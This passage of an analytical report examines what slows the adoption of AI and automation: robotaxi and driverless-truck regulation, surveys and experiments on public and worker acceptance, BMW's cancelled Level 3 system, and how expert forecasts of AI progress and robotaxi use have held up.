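Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August, and Kodiak quickly put a handful of trucks on the road near its office. So the ban had been holding back testing, though the trucks still need a safety driver. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, the main truckers' union, had sued a few days earlier to repeal the rules. If the union wins, the ban could return.

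Federal rules created a smaller obstacle. A driver who stops on a highway shoulder must normally set out warning devices such as reflective triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. In autumn 2026 the federal truck safety agency let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truckers, said the change relaxes safety standards for an industry that resists even minimal transparency, according to Land Line. A road test could check his claim about safety by measuring how well approaching drivers notice the beacons.

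Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. To get from 200 to 30,000 in four years, the fleet would have to grow about 3.5 times every year. The plan shows what Aurora hopes to sell, and is weak evidence of what it will deliver. It also depends on more states opening their roads, because a long-distance truck has to cross state lines while a robotaxi can stay in one city. Pennsylvania, with about 362,000 trucking jobs, is still at an early stage. Its House has voted for a one-year study of driverless vehicles, including their effect on jobs, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*

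### China and Europe

Analysts at the bank JPMorgan, quoted by Pethokoukis, consider regulation the main constraint on robotaxis outside China and some American states. Caixin's *监管如何影响AI发展*, a July 2026 column on how regulation affects AI, puts more weight on the size of the market. It argues that China and the United States each have a huge and fairly uniform home market over which a company can spread its development costs, while a European start-up may face more than 20 sets of rules. The American market is hardly uniform for robotaxis, though, and Waymo grew anyway by entering a few large cities in friendly states.

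Taxi drivers in Wuhan, China, also complained in 2024 that Baidu's cheap driverless rides were taking their customers, but the service continued. Unions led much of the opposition in New York and Boston, whereas China has no independent unions. This comparison is weaker than one between American cities because Baidu's cars may perform differently from Waymo's.

Legal permission alone has not been enough in Europe. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, yet the largest fleets grew in American and Chinese cities. Weak demand has also held back automation in some private cars. In March 2026 BMW cancelled a system for its new 7 Series that would have driven the car in some conditions, with the driver ready to take over. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the system would have cost German buyers nearly $6,000 and that BMW said too few wanted it.

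London may provide a better test because many of its streets are as old and irregular as Boston's. Waymo was testing in London in June 2026 and had planned to expand there during the year. A good safety record there would weaken the argument that Boston's streets are too difficult for driverless cars.

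## What the public and workers will accept: surveys and experiments

New York still requires a human driver in self-driving cars because a plan to relax the rule lacked support. How long such a rule lasts depends partly on why people support it. Researchers can survey people about their reasons, and in a few experiments they have tested how people respond when their own work is at stake.

### Which jobs Americans would give to AI

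In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance, which fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which don't. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated ten randomly chosen occupations, so each occupation received about 25 ratings.

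*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Raters read the US government's standard description of a job, then said whether AI, "given current capabilities", should help workers with the core tasks or take over those tasks completely. They answered again after imagining an AI that did the core tasks better than people and at a much lower cost.

Friis and Riley counted the public as supporting automation of an occupation if a majority of its raters did. A majority supported automating 30.0% of occupations with today's AI (95% confidence interval 27.1% to 33.0%) and 58.3% with the better and cheaper AI (55.1% to 61.5%). The same people answered both questions in the same order, which may have enlarged the change, since asking a second question like this tends to prompt a different answer. But the 28-point increase suggests that much of the resistance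 is about performance.

Friis and Riley measured "moral repugnance", the belief that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits, to find the objections that would outlast any improvement in AI. Raters responded to seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines", and their responses were averaged into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as repugnant to automate only if the 95% confidence interval for its mean score lay entirely above 4, and 12% of occupations met this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the blog Market Design, lists scores from both ends of the scale.

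| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Athletes probably score high for the same reason that chess organisers exclude engines. The score for therapists suggests that a ban on AI therapy like the one in Illinois could keep its public support even if chatbots became much better.

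Friis and Riley also compared people's repugnance at automating occupations with what AI can do. AI is already fairly capable of the work of school psychologists and fraud examiners, but people object to its use there. For cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept more automation than AI can yet provide. The occupations people object to automating tend to pay more and employ more White and female workers, so this resistance could widen some inequalities and narrow others.

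### Why the other 42% is not all refusal on principle

Even with the better and cheaper AI, 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, but only 12% met the test for repugnance. If all of that 12% falls within the 42%, as seems likely, about 30% of occupations lacked majority support even though raters did not clearly find automating them wrong.

The raters may have been split on some of those occupations. With 25 raters, 13 votes make a majority, and the margin of error on a share near one half is about 20 percentage points either way. Some people may have wanted AI to help the workers without replacing them. Others may have doubted that an AI could ever do the job so well, or worried about the people it would put out of work.

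The 12% also depends on the number of raters. If individual scores for an occupation have a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the margin of error with 25 raters is about 0.6, so the mean has to exceed about 4.6 before the occupation counts as repugnant. With more raters, the margin would shrink, and more occupations would count as repugnant or as clearly acceptable. The percentages also weight every occupation equally, regardless of how many people it employs, so they don't show what share of jobs the public would protect.

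*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose AI, but that most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. These findings are compatible with Friis and Riley's, since a firm minority of opponents can coexist with a majority that accepts automation in most occupations. Such a minority can still matter a great deal if it organizes.

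People worry about AI making professional judgements when no professional is involved. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 587 American adults judged 100 uses of AI. Relying on AI for medical advice without a healthcare professional scored 2.98 for acceptability, about the same as letting AI manage elections (2.99) and below letting it decide promotions (3.64). Rules that keep a doctor in charge therefore have some public support.

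### What workers want to hand over

People may feel differently about their own work, and about parts of a job rather than the whole. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write it, because "that wouldn't be my contribution".

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked about single tasks on a much larger scale. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks that people do on computers. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether automation threatened their job, they rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do so completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). A group of 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could automate each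 task, with at least two rating each one.

Workers wanted 46.1% of the tasks automated, meaning that the average rating for those tasks was above 3 ("moderately"). Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6.2% averaged 2 or less, so for most tasks workers were lukewarm or disagreed with one another. In arts, design and media, workers wanted only 17.1% of tasks automated. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

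Combining the two sets of ratings gives four zones.

| Zone | Workers want automation | Experts think AI can do it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | Neither workers nor the technology |
| Red light | No | Yes | Workers' objections |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | No | The technology |
| Low priority | No | No | Both |

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives examples of occupations with tasks in three of these zones. Logistics analysts and municipal court clerks have red-light tasks, technical writers and video game designers have tasks that need better technology, and art directors and ticket agents have low-priority tasks.

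The experts made their ratings in early 2025, so the capability half of the table is out of date. As AI improves, some tasks move from "R&D opportunity" to "green light", but others move from "low priority" to "red light". What workers wanted was only weakly related to what AI could do (a correlation of 0.17), so both kinds of move should be common. Better technology would then expose worker resistance that nobody notices today because AI can't yet do those tasks well enough.

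Some of that resistance would also fade if AI performed better. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities. Performance was also the most common complaint in Friis and Riley's survey.

Workers' stated desire for automation is a poor guide to who uses AI. The ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the winter before the survey. Some of these occupations may be small, and Claude is only one product, but the workers who most wanted automation were not its heaviest users.

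### Following AI advice while an evaluator watches

Workers may also hold back from AI because of how it makes them look. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, in July 2025. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second one at double the pay, partly on the advice of a human resources (HR) specialist. It went as follows:

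1. The worker saw a blurred image and picked one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle".
2. An AI gave its own answer. Workers knew that it was right 85% of the time.
3. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep the first choice or switch to the AI's.
4. After 50 images, the HR specialist scored the worker.

In the control group, the HR specialist saw only how many of the worker's final answers were correct. In a second group, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI.

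Workers in the control group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the specialist could see their switches, the figure fell to 26.2%, a drop of about 14%. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, which is a little over one extra mistake per 50 images. Both differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. In a third group, Almog told workers that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but this did not help.

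The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, with pay that depended on picking accurate partners. These raters penalized three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Other evidence suggested that workers mainly feared seeming unsure of their own judgement.

Hiding AI use reduced accuracy by a fairly small amount. A worker who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 85%, almost 6 points better than the control group, whose use of AI the specialist couldn't see. So most of the lost accuracy came from people trusting their own judgment too much, and less than a third came from concern about the evaluator.

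Almog thinks the effect could be larger in ordinary workplaces, where the criteria for promotion are vaguer. It could also be smaller, because few employers announce that they will count how often an employee takes the computer's advice. The task with blurred bicycles is very different from medicine, but Almog cites another study in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI. That may be one reason few American doctors ask a chatbot for a second opinion, although nobody has shown this.

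### Managers who heard about job losses

Managers can slow down a technology that both executives and workers are willing to use. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, assigned at random: one about AI's effect on productivity, one about its potential to displace workers, or a neutral one about AI companies. The managers then said what they planned to do about AI and staffing.

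Managers who had watched the video on job losses were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than the neutral group. About two thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't rejecting AI to protect staff. They seem to have become more cautious about change in general.

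The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Most managers already liked AI, and about 70% expected their teams to use more of it over the next year. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video increased willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations.

People reported these intentions minutes after watching a video. Merritt and colleagues did not check whether any manager later cancelled a purchase or a vacancy, and the effect may have worn off within days. But managers and workers can obstruct a technology. Merritt and colleagues cite an earlier study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misinformed the owners about a cost-saving technique and few factories adopted it.

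More dramatic figures on workplace resistance deserve some suspicion. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 29% of employees in one survey, and 44% of the youngest, had sabotaged their company's AI strategy. The survey's definition of sabotage included refusing to use the company's tools and deliberately producing bad work, but also using unapproved AI tools, which is closer to enthusiasm for AI than to resistance. Writer, one of the two companies behind the survey, sells AI to businesses.

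### Polls on driverless cars and half a million rides a week

Driverless cars provide the best comparison between what people say and what they do, because anyone in a city where they operate as taxis can hail one. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) reports the answers to questions that the polling company Gallup asked in 2018 and repeated in October 2025.

| Share of American adults | 2018 | 2025 |
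|---|---|---|
| Expect driverless cars to be common within five years | 19% | 31% |
| Would own or lease one if they were widely available | 19% | 19% |
| Think roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars | 28% | 19% |
| Think roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars | 47% | 58% |

People increasingly expect driverless cars, but they want them no more than before and trust them less. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

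Yet Waymo sells more than half a million rides a week, up from the 250,000 reported earlier in USC Marshall's *The driverless future is coming. Will a safety net follow?* A robotaxi company can grow for years even if most Americans wouldn't get into its cars. The United States has about 270 million adults, so 7% is roughly 19 million people. If each of them took one ride every nine months, they would take about half a million rides a week.

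A robotaxi company needs only a minority of people as customers, but changing the law usually takes a majority, and people who would never ride in a robotaxi can still vote against it. UC San Diego's *Americans don't just fear driverless cars will crash* reports that about 85% of respondents thought widespread use of driverless cars would lead to job losses for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. More than 46% thought it would widen the income gap, and about 6% thought it would narrow it.

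The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) gives the sample as 4,631 adults from Pew's regular panel. The study reanalysed survey data, so the answers may be some years old. The study's lead author, Behram Wali, warned of a backlash if nobody addresses the fears. Axios summarized the research as showing more worry about jobs than safety, but the 85% figure can't show that because it measures what people expect, and someone who loves robotaxis could also expect them to replace drivers. Opposition over jobs has clearly affected policy where drivers have organized, as in New York and Boston. The survey is weaker evidence that the wider public would act on the same concern.

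### BMW's traffic-jam option

BMW's cancelled self-driving option tested demand for a legal product. It offered "Level 3" automation, which lets the driver look away until the car alerts them to take over. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced it for customers in Germany at speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. German law allowed drivers to watch a film or read a book while it was on, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

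BMWBlog gives the price as €5,110, and heise gives it as €6,000. The system did not work in construction zones, in rain, or below 3°C. At €6,000, a driver who kept the car for five years and spent 50 hours a year in jams where the system worked would pay €24 for each hour of reading. At 10 such hours a year, the driver would pay €120 an hour.

BMW blamed weak demand and limited benefit to customers for its decision to abandon Level 3 automated driving. Mercedes-Benz had already retreated from its own Level 3 system. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) suggests that both companies concluded that the technology was expensive and useful in only a few situations. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) adds that BMW had managed but not solved the problem of handing control back to the driver.

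The barrier was economic, with a technical cause. The low sales show only that most buyers did not think this version was worth the money. They did not necessarily object to a car that drives itself, and one that worked at full motorway speed in the rain might have sold well at the same price.

### What a hypothetical question leaves out

Gallup asked about owning or leasing a driverless car without mentioning a price. BMW's customers had to consider both the price of its system and the weather in which it would work, so a person could honestly answer yes to Gallup and still decline to buy the system.

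Friis and Riley's question, by contrast, included a much lower cost but did not mention what would happen to the workers. Merritt and colleagues found that two minutes of information about job losses changed managers' plans, so the 58% might have been lower if the question had described the redundancies. Support for automating an occupation may also weaken when a particular hospital or school announces that it will automate those jobs.

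People can also misreport what they already do. Almog cites a study in which people under-reported their use of AI, even in a low-stakes university survey, because they thought it would look bad. If that is common, surveys make AI look less accepted at work than it is. Surveys can therefore err in either direction, so no single correction can make their answers a forecast of behaviour.

### Whether experience changes minds

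People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. Bishop reports that 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of other adults. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 that used a looser definition, which included people who were "somewhat comfortable". By that definition, 72% of past riders and 21% of others would be comfortable riding alone.

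The rides may have reassured people, but the riders also chose to take them. They were more likely to be young, well paid and highly educated, and nervous people presumably took an ordinary taxi. Past riders would therefore be more comfortable than everyone else even if the rides changed nobody's mind. To measure the effect of the ride itself, researchers would have to offer free rides to people chosen at random and survey them before and after, along with a similar group who got no offer.

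National polls offer little evidence that familiarity alone leads people to accept robotaxis. Trust in their safety fell between Gallup's two polls, even as they became a common sight in several cities. But most Americans had not ridden in one, so their opinions probably came from the news.

Having ridden in a driverless car also makes little difference to some views. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take control of a driverless car if something goes wrong, and just as many want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in one were as likely to hold each of these views as people who had not.

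## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Experts may forecast either whether an AI system will be able to do a task or how many people will use it. A capability forecast comes true when one laboratory succeeds, even if the system is illegal or too expensive to sell.

The wording of a question determines which kind of forecast it produces. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about tasks such as folding laundry for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These questions were purely about capability, because a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it would choose to (Levermore, 2023).

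Even capability forecasts depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave an even chance within 122 years.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute since June 2025, covers both kinds of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy. About once a month, they answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. For quantities, they usually give a middle estimate, a low one that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. A full year's participation pays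 $2,000, and there are prizes for accuracy. Members of the public also answer, as do "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $1,071,000 for the panel as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It may therefore have an interest in results that make AI look powerful. But the panel's forecasts could have been more alarming, since the median LEAP expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

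In November 2025, the institute corrected its description of one result. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and everyone else "moderate" would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that "rapid" would get the most votes. LEAP's questions on driverless cars and mathematics don't have this problem, because they concern events outside the panel.

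There is also a dispute over the institute's summary of a February 2026 survey on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the summary's use of the word "bullish". Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest too.

### One ride in five by 2030

LEAP's first survey asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. The table gives each group's median forecast. The institute's estimate for late 2024 was 0.27%.

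| Group | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |

Going from 0.27% to 20% is a 74-fold increase. Six doublings give a 64-fold increase, so the experts were predicting slightly more than one doubling a year for six years.

The institute's method gives a rough estimate of the current share, for which no official figure exists. The institute divided Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which would be 0.5% of trips if the total hasn't changed. The 36,000 figure actually dates from April 2025, so the share took about 19 months to double.

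The share would now have to grow about 2.5-fold every year to reach 20% by the end of 2030. If it keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be about 3% by then. The forecasts for 2027 look worse, because the experts' 7% would require 13-fold growth in little more than a year, and even the superforecasters' 2% would require almost fourfold growth.

One optimistic panelist extrapolated from Waymo's plan to expand from 1,500 cars to 3,500 by 2026, and forecast 104,000 cars and 18% of trips by the end of 2030. Waymo has beaten that plan, with 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026. But the panelist assumed about 24 rides per car each day, and Waymo's half a million rides a week come to only about 16. Some of the cars may not have been carrying passengers yet, but the fleet has grown faster than the number of rides.

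Some panelists with low forecasts thought that Waymo's technology needed too much preparation for each new area, or that ice and snow would slow Waymo down. Others cited fares 30% to 40% above those of Uber and Lyft, differing state rules, and resistance from drivers and unions. Events in New York and Boston have since supported the last two points.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says that capabilities build up quickly but companies have to deal with regulations city by city. He still forecast 17.3% for 2030 because he expected the number of rides to double every year.

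LEAP also asked experts what would slow AI adoption in general. The median expert predicted that in 2030, 40% of the panel would say unreliability had significantly slowed adoption, and 40% would say the same about the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. The figures were 30% to 35% for regulation and cultural resistance. These are again predictions of how the panel will vote, but they suggest that experts see technical and organizational problems as slightly more serious than legal and social ones.

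### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in its LEAP survey whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. Between August 18 and September 15, 277 experts answered. Their median forecast was a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

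On September 8, 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The experts had thought such a solution more likely than not by 2040, so they were wrong mainly about the timing.

It is hard to say how wrong the experts were, because LEAP's question depends on the Clay Institute recognizing a solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. It took seven years to recognize the solution to the first problem. LEAP's question for the end of 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", although the solution already exists. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. Other experts' doubts about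 2030 may also have been partly about the institute's timetable rather than about AI.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus were cautious too. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) doesn't require forecasters to guess a year, and 230 people put the chance at 38%. Another question (Metaculus, 2024) has a median forecast of December 2035 for AI to solve a problem independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal, but only 17 people had answered it.

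### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers and received responses from 352. Enough time has passed to score many of the forecasts they collected. For some of the milestones, the table shows the date by which the researchers saw an even chance of success and what has happened since. Outcomes up to February 2023 come from Levermore's check of the milestones, and later ones come from the evidence on each capability.

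| Milestone | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Met; Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | Not met by February 2023, though AlphaStar had come close in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | About 2022 | Not met by February 2023; a leading model folded shirts with 80% success in 2026, using arms new to the task |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | 2023 or 2024 | Not met by February 2023; programs beat professionals in 9 of 15 language pairs in 2025 |
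| Beat a human in a 5 km race | 2026 | A robot ran a half marathon faster than any human in April 2026 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Driverless trucks run on a few routes |

The poker forecast was accurate. Translation came a year or two late at most, and perhaps on time, since matching professionals is harder than matching an ordinary bilingual person. Laundry is already more than four years late if the standard is human reliability. The truck forecast may come true on easy highways, but the industry experts surveyed in McKinsey's *Where to next?* don't expect fully autonomous trucking to be viable until 2032.

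Levermore judged that laboratories had met 10 of the survey's 32 milestones, about one more than the forecasts implied. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the milestone was met and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast.

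Despite that respectable average, the forecasts erred in both directions. Experts gave eight milestones at least an even chance of being met by about the start of 2022, and laboratories had met four of them when Levermore checked. The other four were laundry and three video-game tasks. Laboratories had also already met six milestones that experts gave an even chance only by 2026, including writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. Some of the video-game milestones may have appeared unmet because few laboratories had much reason to master games such as Angry Birds, and Levermore could count only what they had shown publicly.

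The researchers' forecasts were least accurate in mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of devising and proving top-level theorems by 2066. OpenAI's system produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem 40 years before that date, though it did not devise the problem.

Researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In Grace's 2023 survey, the median date for human-level AI was 2047, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the earlier dates reflect real progress or are another case of experts placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that happens this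 century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### Robotaxi forecasts from 2017

Forecasts of robotaxi use have done much worse. In April 2017 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that shared driverless electric cars could cover about a quarter of all miles driven in the United States by 2030 (METRO Magazine, *25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared self-driving e-cars*, 2017). At today's level of driving, that would be 800 billion miles a year. All the driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026 come to about 0.03% of that.

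A month later, the think tank RethinkX went further, forecasting that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030, and that driverless fleets would make up 60% of those remaining (Electric Cars Report, 2017). That would be about 26 million driverless vehicles, almost 6,000 times as many as Waymo has. RethinkX expected cost to cause this change once governments approved the cars, but several states have approved them and robotaxis are still a tiny share of traffic there. Neither forecast has reached its deadline, but both are almost certain to fail.

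Later forecasts are more modest, and forecasters have pushed some of them back further. McKinsey's experts now expect large-scale robotaxi service in 2030, a year later than they did in its 2023 survey. They also moved their forecast for city trials of self-driving private cars from 2030 to 2032, and for self-driving trucking from 2031 to 2032. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, which it attributes to the cost of software, infrastructure and expansion. S&P Global Mobility predicted in 2023 that driverless cars would not become widespread for at least a decade, and that forecast has held up well so far.

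Goldman Sachs forecasts that in 2030 there will be 35,000 robotaxis, with about 8% of the American ride-hailing market. LEAP's superforecasters predict the same share. Banks and consulting firms sell advice about new markets, so they have an interest in making those markets look large. This incentive may help explain the forecasts of 2017, but not why LEAP's experts, whom the institute pays to be accurate, also seem to have been too optimistic.

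### Do experts underrate software and overrate machines?

These results suggest that experts underrate what AI can do on a computer and overrate how fast machines will spread in the physical world. The best test is a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, because it covered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

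Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about physical technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Both errors fit the pattern, although neither concerns AI.

Epoch AI's analysis of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025 doesn't fit this pattern. Their median forecast for the top score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On a programming benchmark they expected 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part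 of that error, but the forecasters still underestimated how much people would pay to use AI.

Chatbots can spread quickly because anyone with a phone can use one, while a robotaxi company has to buy cars and get permission in each new place. But rules can hold back software too, as payment rules do in radiology, so the type of barrier may matter more than whether the product is physical.

This evidence comes from very few cases. Robotaxis are the only AI technology here with a real record of forecasts about physical deployment, and several forecasts about one technology are not independent tests. The laundry milestone took longer than researchers expected, but the running robot arrived on time. Consultants made most of the robotaxi forecasts, while AI researchers made the forecasts for the 2016 milestones. Some of the apparent difference between software and machines may therefore be a difference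 between forecasters.

A simple extrapolation is a useful check on any of these forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. For robotaxis, such a formula gives the 3% share in 2030, but that estimate relies on just two data points and could be far too low if a state as large as New York changed its law.
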